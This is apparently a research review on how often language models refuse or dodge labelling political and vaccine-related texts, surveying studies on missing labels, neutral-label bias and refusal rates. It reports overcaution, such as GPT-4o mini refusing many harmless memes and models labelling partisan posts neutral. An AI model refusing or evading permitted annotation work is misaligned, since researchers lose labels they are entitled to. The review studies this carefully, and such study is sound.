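| Subject | GPT-3.5 accuracy without examples | Tweets on which the human annotators first disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine acceptance | 89% | 27% |
| Preventing infection | 89% | 21% |
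| Safety and efficacy | 87% | 23% |
| Vaccine requirements for work or travel | 83% | 26% |
| Side effects | 79% | 20% |
| Trust in policymakers | 76% | 25% |
| Misinformation and conspiracy theories | 72% | 24% |

The two subjects with the lowest scores are arguably the most politically charged, and the human annotators disagreed about them no more than about vaccine acceptance, where GPT-3.5 did best. The model may have avoided controversy, or it may just have had more trouble interpreting conspiracy theories, especially since the researchers had removed punctuation, hashtags and common function words from the tweets. Separating these explanations would require knowing how many of the errors were "neutral" labels on tweets that took a side, but Biswas and colleagues don't break the errors down by label.

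Their figures for conspiracy theories are also slightly inconsistent. The overall accuracy of 72% is lower than both the 73% on tweets that the annotators had disagreed about and the 78% on the others. The ranking of the subjects may be right, but small differences between them aren't very reliable.

The results for vaccine safety, a central issue in the dispute over vaccines, are stronger evidence against frequent refusals. When the two annotators agreed on a tweet, GPT-3.5 gave the same label 96% of the time. If the researchers counted refusals as errors, GPT-3.5 refused to label at most 4% of these tweets. When the annotators disagreed, its accuracy fell to 47%. Both groups of tweets were about vaccine safety, so human disagreement explains the errors better than the topic does, although it can't show why GPT-3.5 failed on a particular tweet.

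Biswas and colleagues don't report any refusals or say how they would have handled them, so their paper can't show that there were none. If they asked the model again after it refused, or excluded the tweets it refused to label from the calculation, the 4% limit doesn't hold.

### Seven models on HPV vaccine tweets

Sun, Pendyala and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Social Media Annotation of HPV Vaccine Skepticism and Misinformation*, compared more models on a different vaccine, the one against human papillomavirus (HPV). HPV can cause cancer, and the vaccine has its own political controversies in the United States. Three research assistants labelled 1,050 tweets from the first half of 2023 as "in favor", "against" or "neutral or unclear". The researchers kept only the 756 tweets on which all three agreed, of which 367 were in favour, 327 against and 62 neutral or unclear.

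They drew examples for the prompts from half of these tweets and used the other half, 378 tweets, as the test set. They tested each tweet with 42 versions of the prompt, which had basic or detailed instructions and between 0 and 30 examples. The detailed instructions told the model it was an expert content analyst, defined each label at length and warned that mistakes "may have costly consequences".

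The main score was macro F1, which has a maximum of 1. For each label, F1 combines precision (of the tweets given the label, the share that should have it) with recall (of the tweets that should have the label, the share that were given it). Macro F1 averages these scores across the labels, so the neutral label counts as much as each of the others even though few tweets are neutral.

GPT-4 Turbo did best, scoring 0.90 with detailed instructions and six examples, two for each label, and 0.89 with no examples. With the same instructions and no examples, the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 scored 0.87 and OpenAI's cheaper GPT-4o-mini scored 0.86. Models that regularly refused to label vaccine posts could hardly have scored so well unless the researchers repaired the missing labels afterwards, which is a real possibility.

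Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, had the weakest result, scoring 0.64 with detailed instructions and no examples. Its score rose to 0.84 when the prompt included three labelled tweets, one for each label. These tweets were also about the HPV vaccine, so the topic alone can't explain the lower score. Mixtral more likely had trouble interpreting the instructions. But examples can also get a model to answer when it would otherwise refuse, so this doesn't rule out refusals.

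You can't tell from scores like these whether a model overuses the neutral label. Suppose a model's only mistake was to label 10% of the non-neutral test tweets as neutral. There were about 347 non-neutral tweets and 31 neutral ones, so the model would add about 35 false neutral labels to 31 correct ones. Its macro F1 would be 0.84, close to the scores of several real models. A model that made different mistakes could get the same score. A table of which labels each model confused would show the difference, but Sun and colleagues report only the summary scores.

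Their choice of tweets probably also made the task easier. They removed 294 of the 1,050 tweets (28%) because the annotators disagreed. This made the gold labels more reliable, but a cautious model would be most likely to avoid labelling tweets like the ones they removed. They acknowledge that performance on ambiguous tweets remains uncertain.

### How an apology can disappear from the results

In an appendix, Sun and colleagues list eleven kinds of badly formatted reply, including "Empty responses", "No label" and "Apologies or hallucinations". This is the most direct sign in either study that a model sometimes failed to label a vaccine post for a reason that looks like refusal. They give no counts or examples, and they don't say which models apologised. A model might have apologised because it was refusing on safety grounds or because it didn't understand the tweet, and grouping apologies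 with hallucinations makes it even harder to tell which.

The failures can't be seen in the scores because the researchers dealt with them by hand. A program accepted a reply if it began with a label or contained only one. In ambiguous cases, a person read the reply and "assigned the correct label". That works well for a reply such as "The tweet isn't neutral; it is against", which contains two labels but has a clear meaning. But an apology that states no stance has no label to recover. If the person supplied the tweet's correct label, the model got credit for an answer it never gave. If the person recorded an error, the score was fair, but the refusal looked like any other mistake.

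Refusals can be lost from the data even if nobody has decided how to handle them. Törnberg's 2023 how-to guide, written for students and researchers with little programming experience, includes a sample program that prompts GPT-4 to give a speech a populism rating from 0 to 2, followed by a semicolon and a brief reason. The program splits the reply at the semicolon and stores the two parts. A reply such as "I'm sorry, I can't rate this speech" contains no semicolon, so the program, as printed, would stop with an error.

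When the user restarts the program, it picks at random from the speeches that still have no score, so it eventually sends the refused speech again. Since refusals vary between attempts, GPT-4 might well give a score the second time. The dataset would then be complete, and the researcher might remember only that the program had crashed. This is teaching code, and nothing suggests that it hid any refusals in practice. But a vaccine study that used a similar program could truthfully report a label for every post without the researchers learning how often the model had refused.

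Sun and colleagues ran five of their seven models on their own server, so a company's filter can't have caused any apology from those five, though it might have caused one from GPT-4 Turbo or GPT-4o-mini. Naming the model that gave each apology would have helped readers find the cause.

### Newer models and politically balanced labels

The models in these two studies are several generations old. Newer models probably refuse to label vaccine posts less often, judging by the classic over-refusal tests. But high accuracy in 2023 or 2024 doesn't guarantee that a later model will behave the same way, since developers change their safety training and filters with each release.

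Recent work has also changed how researchers obtain human labels. *Investigating Vaccine Buyer's Remorse* (2026) examines social media comments for signs that people regret getting a COVID-19 vaccine, and compares models with and without examples in the prompt. For the benchmark, one Republican, one Democrat and one Independent labelled each comment separately, and the majority decided the final label. The researchers recruited the annotators, all American citizens, in equal numbers from the three groups through Prolific, a website for paid research participants.

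This design matters for detecting evasion because a neutral label is wrong only if the gold label is right. Some readers would see regret in a comment such as "Two doses and I still got COVID. Make of that what you will," while others would see a plain report of what happened. If their politics influenced the reading, a panel drawn mostly from one party could make a model's neutral label look like evasion when readers from the other party would have chosen it too.

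A majority vote reduces this risk but hides the disagreement. If researchers kept the three votes separate, they could check whether a model chooses "neutral" mainly for comments that divide the parties or also for comments that Republicans, Democrats and Independents all read the same way. The second pattern would give much better reason to suspect that the model was avoiding an answer.

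## How often do models leave political texts unlabelled?

The vaccine studies don't give a refusal rate, but researchers have counted missing labels in related tasks, such as judging stance on climate change, spotting fake news and classifying hate speech. On most of these tasks, large models from 2024 and 2025 left fewer than 1% of texts unlabelled. Some rates above 10% resulted from prompts that worked badly or instructions that allowed the model to skip a text, while others have no established cause. The clearest count of open refusals is for memes, of which GPT-4o mini, a cheap OpenAI model from 2024, refused to label almost three in ten.

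### Missing labels in 37 tasks

The largest set of figures comes from *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025), which collected 13 million labels from 18 models. The researchers took 37 annotation tasks from 21 existing datasets and used five to seven prompts for each, reusing prompts from earlier studies where they could. The models were GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini from OpenAI and 16 open-weight models from Meta (Llama), Alibaba (Qwen) and Google (Gemma). Replies were limited to 20 tokens. A program searched each reply for a valid category and counted the text as a non-response if it found none.

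The table gives the rates for the tasks closest to political controversy and, for comparison, one about jokes. The number before the "B" in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Task | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | Highest of the 18 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stance on climate change in news sentences | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.9% (Llama 3.2 1B) |
| Stance in tweets about content moderation | 0.1% | 0.1% | 13.6% (Qwen 2.5 1.5B) |
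| News articles: left, right or centre | 0.0% | 0.0% | 9.1% (Llama 3.2 1B) |
| Politicians' tweets: one of two political classes | 9.8% | 8.5% | 22.6% (Qwen 3 1.7B) |
| British party manifestos: economic left or right | 8.2% | 6.3% | 16.6% (Qwen 3 8B) |
| News articles: fake or real | 0.0% | 0.0% | 34.4% (Gemma 3 1B) |
| Headlines on COVID-19, cancer and climate: misinformation or not | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% (Gemma 3 4B) |
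| Tweets: explicit, implicit or no hate speech | 0.0% | 0.0% | 10.2% (Llama 3.2 3B) |
| Implicit hate speech: which type | 0.1% | 0.8% | 24.2% (Llama 3.2 3B) |
| Implicit hate speech: which group it targets | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Jokes: humour | 0.0% | 0.0% | 31.9% (Gemma 3 1B) |

GPT-4o left fewer than 1% of texts unlabelled on 31 of the 37 tasks. The hate speech tweets came from prominent American hate groups, so they were about as offensive as anything a social scientist is likely to label. Even so, all 18 models almost always named the group that a tweet attacked, choosing from a list of 26.

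Two tasks resemble research on vaccine attitudes. In the climate task, models labelled whether a sentence agreed with, disagreed with or was neutral towards the opinion that global warming is a serious concern. Fifteen of the 18 models had a non-response rate of 0.0%. The headlines task includes fact-checked claims about COVID-19, and 17 models had a rate of 0.0% on it. Climate change and COVID-19 are both politically divisive in the United States, so a model that avoided every divisive subject should have had higher non-response rates.

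A non-response rate should normally be at least as high as the refusal rate. Careless label extraction could hide a few refusals, but probably not many on the climate task, where a refusal would have to mention agreement, disagreement or neutrality to be mistaken for a label.

Baumann and colleagues also dropped texts on which the human annotators disagreed. For climate change, they kept a sentence only if at least five of eight crowdworkers agreed on its stance. As in the study of HPV vaccine tweets, this filtering removed some of the texts that a cautious model would be most likely to leave unlabelled, so the near-zero rates apply to fairly clear texts.

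### Why some of the rates are high

Baumann and colleagues interpret non-responses as failures to follow instructions, in which a model writes an explanation or uses the wrong format. They didn't count refusals separately, but comparing tasks gives some support to their interpretation.

Gemma 3 1B failed to label 34.4% of the news articles as fake or real, probably because a model with only a billion parameters can't reliably produce the required answer for some tasks, rather than because it was cautious about accusing a publisher of lying. It also failed on 31.9% of the jokes and 28.9% of short survey answers about the most important issue facing Britain. Yet it failed on only 0.1% of texts in the more sensitive task of detecting hate speech, and it put every news article on the political spectrum. Fake news may still have caused it some extra trouble, since none of the five prompts got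 it to label 99% of the articles, whereas at least one prompt did so for the jokes.

Small models weren't the only ones to produce unusable outputs. GPT-4o did worst on a routine task, sorting tweets from a collection about content moderation into relevant and irrelevant, where 28.6% of its outputs were unusable. Eleven of the 18 models had a rate between 28.6% and 28.7% on this task, and another five were between 14.3% and 14.4%. These rates are about two sevenths and one seventh, and there were seven prompts, so probably one or two prompts failed completely with most models while the others worked. A prompt might have asked for labels that the program didn't recognise. Safety tuning by four different companies is unlikely to have produced the same two fractions.

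The wording of the prompt also affected how often models gave valid labels to politicians' tweets from Törnberg's study of GPT-4. Every model failed on at least 5.5% of the tweets on average, yet for 16 of the 18 models, at least one of the five prompts produced valid labels for at least 99% of them. The tweets were the same each time, so their content alone can't have caused the failures. Some wordings may still have provoked refusals that others did not.

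Another possible explanation is that the models may have answered "neutral" or "neither" when the prompt didn't allow it, and the program discarded the reply. GPT-4o left 9.8% of items unlabelled when classifying politicians' tweets, 8.2% for economic positions in manifestos and 3.0% for social positions in manifestos. All three tasks offered only two categories. When the task was to place whole news articles on the political spectrum, there was a third category for the centre, and GPT-4o labelled every article. Llama 3.1 70B and the largest Qwen 2.5 model followed the same pattern.

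If so, some of these non-responses could be evasions. But a model may have good reason to say that a politician's tweet about a local fair belongs to neither side. Telling the two apart would require reading the discarded replies and checking whether human coders found the same texts easy to label. The explanation is also untested, and the tasks differ in more than the number of categories.

Model size made little difference on the manifestos. The largest Qwen 2.5 model, with 72 billion parameters, failed to label 14.8% of the sentences by economic position, and the smallest, with 1.5 billion, failed on 15.6%. Google's Gemma 3 4B failed on 0.7%, far fewer than GPT-4o. Researchers can't rely on a larger model to follow instructions better on a particular task, although larger models generally do.

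For their main analysis, Baumann and colleagues excluded every combination of model, task and prompt with more than 1% non-responses, so the many wrong conclusions they found came mostly from wrong labels rather than missing ones.

### A gap of 3,303 tweets

In a study of Twitter's ranking algorithm, GPT-4 left a much larger share of texts without usable labels. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the tweets that the algorithm selected for 806 users with the most recent tweets from accounts they followed. The users judged whether each tweet was political, which way it leaned, what emotions its author expressed and whether it was hostile to the other side. The researchers then asked GPT-4 the same questions to check the users' judgements.

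Milli and colleagues submitted 28,301 tweets and got validly formatted responses for 24,998. The other 3,303, or 11.7%, had no usable labels, and they don't give a cause. Some may have been refusals, since many of the tweets were angry and partisan, but the prompt also made formatting errors likely.

GPT-4 had to return eight values for a single tweet, or sixteen if the tweet replied to or quoted another, because it then had to label both. It had to write them in JSON, a data format in which one misplaced character can make the whole response unreadable. The prompt also told GPT-4 to write "NULL" for political questions that didn't apply, but standard JSON accepts only lower-case "null". If GPT-4 sometimes copied the capitals and the program accepted only standard JSON, the failures would have affected tweets that were not political.

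Refusals should be more common among hostile political tweets, whereas the problem with "NULL" should be more common among tweets about sport or pets. Users had rated both the tweets that GPT-4 labelled and those it failed on, so comparing the ratings of the two groups could distinguish these explanations by showing whether the missing tweets were unusually political or hostile.

When Milli and colleagues compared results from human and GPT-4 labels, they calculated both using only the 24,998 tweets with a valid GPT-4 response. The two sets of labels led to similar conclusions, except that GPT-4 judged the algorithm's political tweets to be even angrier than people did. The comparison is fair for those tweets, but it can't show whether GPT-4 would have agreed with people about the other 3,303.

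The 11.7% is therefore a rate of unusable output, not GPT-4's refusal rate. It falls within the range that Baumann and colleagues found for tasks where the prompt, rather than the subject, seems to have caused most of the problems.

### When "not political" is an allowed answer

A model can also be right to leave a text unscored. In *Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging*, Le Mens and Gallego (2024) asked models to place tweets by members of the United States Congress on a scale from 0 (extremely left) to 100 (extremely right), and to answer "NA" if a tweet had no political content. GPT-4o scored 557 of 899 tweets and left 342 (38%) unscored.

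Le Mens and Gallego tested whether the unscored tweets lacked political content. They had already recruited 597 Americans to rate the tweets on the same scale or choose "Not Applicable", with about 20 people seeing each tweet. If a model skipped tweets because they weren't political, fewer people should have placed those tweets on the scale.

On average, 18.7 people placed each tweet that GPT-4o scored, compared with 11.6 for each tweet it didn't score. This large difference makes it very unlikely that GPT-4o widely refused to score the most political tweets.

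But 11.6 out of about 20 is still a majority. GPT-4o declined to score many tweets in which more than half of the human raters saw some political position. It may have used a stricter definition of political content than they did, or avoided some judgements it could have made. The averages don't show which, because they may combine tweets that almost no raters placed politically, such as birthday greetings, with partisan tweets that nearly all of them placed.

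Results for other models make a difference in strictness the more plausible explanation:

| Model | Tweets without a score | Average number of people who placed those tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 8 (0.9%) | 4.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 59 (6.6%) | 7.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 273 (30.4%) | 10.5 |
| GPT-4o | 342 (38.0%) | 11.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 430 (47.8%) | 12.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 514 (57.2%) | 13.5 |
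| Llama 2 13B | 734 (81.6%) | 16.5 |

An average of 16.0 people gave a position for each of the 899 tweets. A model that skips only a few tweets should skip the least political ones, and stricter models should also skip increasingly political ones. The first six rows fit this pattern well.

Le Mens and Gallego's figures for Llama 2 13B go against their hypothesis, although they write that the pattern for every model agrees with it. Llama 2 13B skipped tweets that were slightly more political than average, and the 165 tweets it did score had been placed by an average of only 13.5 people.

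Refusal of political content would produce this pattern. The same model often refused to judge offensiveness in the tests by Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, so refusal is a likely explanation. However, Le Mens and Gallego limited replies to 20 tokens, so a reply that began with a long introduction would have been cut off before the score. Without the replies, it isn't possible to tell how many of the 734 missing scores were refusals. If many were, they are the best evidence in these studies that a model avoided texts *because* they were political.

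Some models also left Democratic tweets without a score more often than Republican ones. GPT-4o did not score 196 of 450 Democratic tweets (43.6%) and 146 of 449 Republican tweets (32.5%). The gap was wider for Mixtral 8x7B, which left 70.2% of Democratic tweets and 44.1% of Republican tweets unscored. A compressed version of Llama 3 70B skipped almost the same number from each party, 98 Democratic and 96 Republican.

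The Democratic tweets may have included more posts that GPT-4o and Mixtral classed as non-political, such as announcements of local grants, or these models may have identified Republican positions more easily. Le Mens and Gallego report the human ratings for scored and unscored tweets but don't divide them by party, so the figures don't establish that any model treated equally political tweets differently. They do show that a seemingly harmless "NA" can be much more common for one party's tweets.

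### The hateful memes that GPT-4o mini refused

Only one of these studies counted open refusals directly. In *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?*, Selvanayagam and Kurti (2025) gave GPT-4o mini 500 memes from a public test set, each labelled by humans as hateful or not. The prompt asked the model to describe the image, explain the text, consider how they interact, state its confidence and then give a label. Three memes were invalid, and the program couldn't process the responses to another ten. The model refused 144 of the remaining 487 (29.6%), with messages such as "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that."

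The published results are confusing about what happened to those refusals. A table headed as excluding them contains these counts:

| | Labelled not hateful | Labelled hateful |
|---|---|---|
| Actually not hateful | 258 | 104 |
| Actually hateful | 12 | 113 |

The four numbers add up to 487, but without the 144 refusals they should add up to only 343. According to an appendix, Selvanayagam and Kurti recorded every refusal as "hateful", with a confidence of 90%, so that they could include all 487 memes in the evaluation. The table must therefore include the refusals, despite its heading.

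The arithmetic confirms this. Subtracting the 144 refusals from the 217 memes in the right-hand column leaves 73 that GPT-4o mini actually labelled hateful, and adding the 270 in the left-hand column gives exactly 343. Refusals therefore made up two thirds of the "hateful" labels in the table.

The 104 harmless memes that the table counts as wrongly labelled hateful include some that GPT-4o mini refused to label. The right-hand column also contains 113 truly hateful memes. Even if GPT-4o mini refused all 113, its other 31 refusals must have been of harmless memes. The number of harmless memes it refused is therefore between 31 and 104.

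At least some of the refusals in the study were needless. For example, GPT-4o mini refused a meme with the text "indians evolution after 15august1947", which the test set labels as not hateful. It also refused memes with a neutral photograph of a Pride parade, a stock photograph of a man in a suit and a popular picture of Leonardo DiCaprio, even when given the picture without the text.

To find out what triggered the refusals, Selvanayagam and Kurti resent the image from each refused meme on its own, with a neutral request to analyse it. GPT-4o mini refused 72 of the 144 images. The researchers conclude that the image triggered half of the refusals and the text the other half, and that separate image and text filters block memes before the model can consider both together.

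The evidence for this conclusion is weak, especially the part about text, because the text was never sent alone. When GPT-4o mini accepted an image by itself, the first refusal might have been caused by the text, the combination of text and image, or the instruction to look for hate. Refusals also vary between attempts, so some images might have been accepted on a second try with nothing changed. A polite apology could come from the model's training as easily as from a separate filter.

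Baumann and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini almost 10,000 tweets from hate groups and asked whether each contained explicit hate speech, implicit hate speech or neither. The model's non-response rate was 0.0%. A filter that blocked slurs regardless of context should have blocked many of these tweets, so the higher non-response rate for memes more likely comes from the images, the long explanation that the meme prompt required, or both. OpenAI could also have changed its safeguards between the two studies.

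The 29.6% rate is therefore a poor guide for social scientists who work only with text. It is a serious concern for those who study memes, although it applies to one model and one prompt.

### Survey answers and repeated requests

Political surveys often include open questions, and people's answers can be blunt. In *Do AIs know what the most important issue is?*, Mellon, Bailey and colleagues (2024) tested six language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta on sorting such answers into 50 categories. The answers came from a British Election Study question about the most important issue facing the country, and each request contained 25 of them.

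The researchers' description of their method mentions missing labels but not refusals. Models "sometimes failed to return a label", so the researchers retried failed requests up to two times. This substantially reduced the number of missing labels for some models, but the final dataset can't show how often a model failed on the first attempt.

Claude 1.3, an early Anthropic model, matched the original human coder on 93.9% of answers in a large test set. If Mellon and colleagues counted missing labels as errors, at most 6.1% of labels were still missing after the repeated requests. A second human coder matched the first on 94.7%, so most of Claude's errors were probably ordinary disagreements rather than missing labels.

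Llama 2 reached only 51.0% on the same test. Much of the problem must have been with choosing among similar categories, though a score that low could also include many refusals. The model did much better, though still worse than most others, when the researchers merged the 50 categories into 13. Merging can make a nearly right label count as correct, but not a missing one.

Baumann and colleagues repeated the task with newer models on 9,922 answers from the same survey. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B labelled every answer, while GPT-4o mini failed on 0.1% and Llama 3.1 8B on 19.1%. The two Llama models are from the same developer and generation, so the difference between them probably reflects ability. These results give no sign that a question about national politics made capable models refuse.

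### Differences between models and over time

Newer models don't always leave fewer texts unlabelled. GPT-3.5 Turbo left 6.6% of the tweets from Congress without a score, while GPT-4 left 31.7%, GPT-4 Turbo 47.8% and GPT-4o 38.0%.

The newer models' scores also matched human judgement more closely, with a correlation of 0.90 or more with the average human rating, compared with 0.76 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each correlation covers only the tweets that the model scored, which favours models that skip difficult ones. Even so, GPT-3.5 Turbo's low rate of missing scores was hardly an advantage, because it often gave a position to tweets in which people saw little politics.

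Meta's Llama 2 models, though released together, varied widely in how many tweets they left without a score. The 13B version left 81.6% unscored and the 70B version 5.8%. The 7B version scored every tweet, but its scores had almost no relation to the human ratings. The newer Llama 3 8B left only 0.9% unscored. Given the variation within Llama 2, the gap between Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B may not simply reflect a correction of excessive caution between generations.

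The same model can leave different shares of texts unlabelled depending on how a researcher runs it. Le Mens and Gallego ran Llama 3 70B on a laptop, with its parameters compressed to save memory, and on a rented server without compression. It left 194 tweets (21.6%) without a score on the laptop and 126 (14.0%) on the server. Both runs used the same prompt, with the randomness setting at or very near zero. Meta's training was also the same, so compression or some other technical difference made the laptop rate more than 50% higher.

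Commercial models can also change without the researcher's involvement. The longitudinal audit that recorded GPT-5's error messages covered requests about more than 400 social issues. It asked models to produce text rather than label it, so its refusal rates don't apply to annotation. But it does show that the form a refusal takes can change with a new version. A program that searches GPT-4.1's replies for apologies would miss GPT-5's error message.

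The evidence on labelling is thinner for recent models. The newest models Baumann and colleagues tested were open models from early 2025, and they tested no Claude or Gemini models. For 2026 models, the closest figure is GPT-5.5's refusal rate of 0.5% when it coded other models' responses for Li, Wang and colleagues. Those responses weren't specifically political.

### Why the rates can't be averaged

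Combining all these figures into one refusal rate would be a mistake, because three groups of researchers tested GPT-4o mini and reported very different numbers.

| Material and judgement | What counted as missing | Rate for GPT-4o mini | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets: explicit, implicit or no hate speech | No recognisable label | 0.0% | Baumann and colleagues |
| Headlines: misinformation or not | No recognisable label | 0.0% | Baumann and colleagues |
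| Tweets about content moderation: stance | No recognisable label | 9.2% | Baumann and colleagues |
| Tweets about content moderation: relevance | No recognisable label | 28.6% | Baumann and colleagues |
| Memes: hateful or not | Open refusal | 29.6% | Selvanayagam and Kurti |
| Tweets from Congress: left–right position | No score, including a permitted "NA" | 30.4% | Le Mens and Gallego |

The last three rates are almost equal, but they probably have different causes and so don't measure a single tendency. Two of the seven prompts probably failed on the relevance task. GPT-4o mini openly refused to label memes. On the tweets from Congress, it mostly seems to have followed an instruction to skip texts without political content.

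An average would also depend on whether the studies are weighted by size. Combining the 9,998 hate speech tweets with the 487 memes gives 144 refusals in 10,485 texts, or 1.4%. Weighting the studies equally gives 14.8%. Neither figure is the refusal rate for tweets or for memes, and a different mixture of the two would give a different result.

The choice of prompts has a similar effect. Baumann and colleagues averaged over several prompts, including some that seem not to have worked at all. A researcher who noticed that a prompt produced no valid labels would fix it before labelling 10,000 tweets, so the average overstates how many labels they would likely be missing. Mellon and colleagues repeated failed requests, which lowers the number of missing labels without making the model more likely to answer the first time.

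Refusal rates from other kinds of request are even less comparable. Reuter and Schulze used many provocative questions. Li, Wang and colleagues used only harmful requests, and most of Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues' labelling prompts asked for the view of a social group. None of these rates predicts how many vaccine posts a model would leave unlabelled.

Comparisons between models are more informative when the texts, the prompt and the definition of a missing label stay the same. On stance towards climate change, the closest of these tasks to vaccine stance, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B both left 0.0% of texts unlabelled. On stance in tweets about content moderation, GPT-4o left 0.1% unlabelled and GPT-4o mini left 9.2%. The rate includes both refusals and answers that didn't use the required wording, so it doesn't show which of these GPT-4o mini produced.

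## Do models avoid taking a side by choosing the neutral label?

Counting missing labels can't show whether a model avoids taking a side by choosing the neutral label, because a model that labelled every controversial post NEITHER would have a non-response rate of zero. Researchers have to compare the models' labels with human ones. Two studies have done this on disputed political subjects, one using Chinese posts about the war in Ukraine and the other using tweets about abortion. In both, models put many texts that took a side into the neutral category. There is much weaker evidence that safety tuning caused this.

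### Posts about the war in Ukraine

In *A bias towards neutrality?*, Rogers and Zhang (2025) connect three studies. For the first, published in 2024, they collected more than 14,000 posts about the war in Ukraine from Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter. The posts date from February 2022 to July 2023. They searched for pro-Russian, pro-Ukrainian and general terms, plus further keywords found in the first results.

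The researchers gave the posts to GPT-3.5 and prompted it to act as a "narratologist". The model had to find five narratives in the text, summarise each in English in at most 20 words, and label each narrative's stance as pro-Russian, pro-Ukraine or neutral. In the prompt, the researchers explained some coded slang, such as a Chinese word for Ukrainian soldiers that merges "Ukraine" and "Nazi", and described neutral narratives as ones that give factual updates and report battlefield developments "without assigning blame".

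GPT-3.5 labelled most of the posts neutral. Rogers and Zhang then displayed the results in diagrams that grouped the posts by narrative and coloured them by stance. Working with subject experts, they corrected the labels they thought were wrong, mostly by changing neutral to pro-Russian. After the corrections, most posts counted as pro-Russian. The researchers concluded that Weibo was amplifying Russian propaganda, whereas GPT-3.5's original labels suggested a fairly neutral discussion.

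Some of the corrections are open to dispute. GPT-3.5 summarised one narrative as "Hungary refuses to support sanctions on Russian nuclear energy" and labelled it neutral. The experts changed the label to pro-Russian and categorised the narrative as criticism of Western sanctions. But the summary is a factual update that blames nobody, which fits the prompt's definition of neutral. GPT-3.5 may have followed that definition while the experts used a broader one.

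Unlike GPT-3.5, the experts also saw similar posts side by side, so they could recognise a propaganda theme in stories that look harmless one at a time. For example, they read a story about a man who left his wife and children for a Ukrainian refugee as part of an effort to stigmatise refugees. The order of GPT-3.5's task may also have made its labels less accurate. It wrote a 20-word summary before it chose the stance, and a summary that short can easily lose the sarcasm or contempt of the original.

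The experts had seen GPT-3.5's labels before they gave their own, which could have biased the comparison in either direction. People who are unsure tend to keep an existing label, which would hide some of the model's errors. But one of the published diagrams shows only narratives that GPT-3.5 had labelled neutral. If the experts checked those more closely than the others, they would have found many neutral labels that should have been pro-Russian and few mistakes of the opposite kind. Having experts label a random sample without seeing the model's answers would have avoided both problems.

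### Four models with different guard rails

The second study, by Leidinger and Rogers, tested how readily models produce stereotypes. The prompts were unfinished questions like those that search engines complete, such as "Why are older men", and covered more than 170 social groups. From the results, Rogers and Zhang ranked four open models by how often they refused, fully or partly:

1. Llama-2 refused most often.
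2. Mistral-7B also refused a majority of the harmful prompts.
3. Qwen-1.5 refused fewer than half.
4. Falcon-7B, from the United Arab Emirates, refused least and often completed the question with an offensive stereotype.

The ranking is only a rough measure of guard rails. For example, Qwen refused more often than Mistral when asked about Asian men. Adding an instruction to be safe raised Llama-2's refusal rate but lowered Mistral's and Qwen's. The ranking also doesn't directly measure caution in labelling, because completing a stereotype is a writing task.

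For the third study, Rogers and Zhang gave these four models the Weibo posts and the original prompt. All four labelled most of the posts neutral. Llama-2 had the strongest neutrality bias, followed by Mistral, Qwen and Falcon, the same order as for refusals. The differences in neutrality bias were small, though the models had differed greatly in how often they refused.

Falcon had by far the weakest guard rails of the four models, yet it was nearly as biased towards neutrality as Llama-2. Guard rails are therefore unlikely to have been the main cause. Most of the neutral labels probably came from something all the models had in common, such as the prompt's definition of neutral, the summary step or the difficulty of Chinese political slang.

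The matching order is also weak evidence. Four models can be ranked in 24 ways, so a given order has about a 4% chance of coming up at random. Three other orders differ from it only by swapping two neighbours, and a researcher might well have counted those as support too, which raises the chance of a match to 4 in 24, or 17%. Rogers and Zhang ran each model only once, at its default settings, and the gaps are so small that a second run might have produced a different order.

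Even a reliable match wouldn't show that guard rails were responsible, because the models differ in many other ways. For instance, Llama-2 and Falcon were trained mostly on English text, which puts them at a disadvantage with Chinese posts.

Rogers and Zhang print five narratives that GPT-3.5 had labelled neutral and the experts pro-Russian, along with the new models' labels:

| Narrative | Llama-2 | Mistral | Qwen-1.5 | Falcon |
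|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian forces capture a Ukrainian who insulted a dead Russian soldier's mother | Neutral | Pro-Russia | Pro-Russia | Pro-Ukraine |
| A British man leaves his family for a Ukrainian refugee | Neutral | Pro-Ukraine | Neutral | Pro-Ukraine |
| Sanctions don't work and harm ordinary people | Pro-Russia | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral |
| Most Russians trust Putin | Pro-Russia | Pro-Russia | Pro-Russia | Pro-Russia |
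| Hungary refuses to sanction Russian nuclear energy | Neutral | Pro-Russia | Neutral | Neutral |

Five narratives are too few to estimate error rates, but they show that models can make errors other than wrongly choosing the neutral label. Falcon labelled two of the five pro-Ukraine, taking a different side from the one the experts saw. Such mistakes make a model look less biased towards neutrality without making it any better at the task. Llama-2 labelled the first narrative neutral, but its summary wrongly said that Russian forces had captured the soldier's mother, so it may have misunderstood the post rather than avoided a judgement.

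Rogers and Zhang acknowledge that they did not ask the models to explain their labels or let them express uncertainty, and they call for more experiments with prompts. They are less cautious in their abstract, where they state that stronger bias mitigation goes with more neutral labelling but don't mention how small the differences were.

### Tweets about abortion

Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, used existing gold labels, which avoids the problem of experts correcting labels they have already seen. He tested three open models with about 7 billion parameters each: Zephyr, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The tweets came from TweetEval, a public collection with human labels, and covered six tasks: hate speech, offensive language, stance on abortion, sentiment, emotion and irony. Each model did every task with four prompts:

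- The plain prompt told the model that it was labelling text for a research dataset.
- The safety prompt called it "a responsible AI assistant" committed to avoiding harm, and told it that its alignment with human values was being evaluated.
- The depersonalised prompt called it "a deterministic text-classification function" and ruled out opinions.
- The reasoning prompt let it think briefly before giving the label.

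The abortion task had 280 tweets. By the gold labels, 67.5% were against abortion, 16.4% were in favour and 16.1% were neither. The models found far less opposition:

| Prompt | Zephyr | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 27.9% | 43.9% | 43.9% |
| Safety | 25.0% | 37.1% | 46.1% |
| Depersonalised | 28.2% | 38.2% | 47.1% |
| Reasoning | 29.6% | 53.9% | 40.7% |

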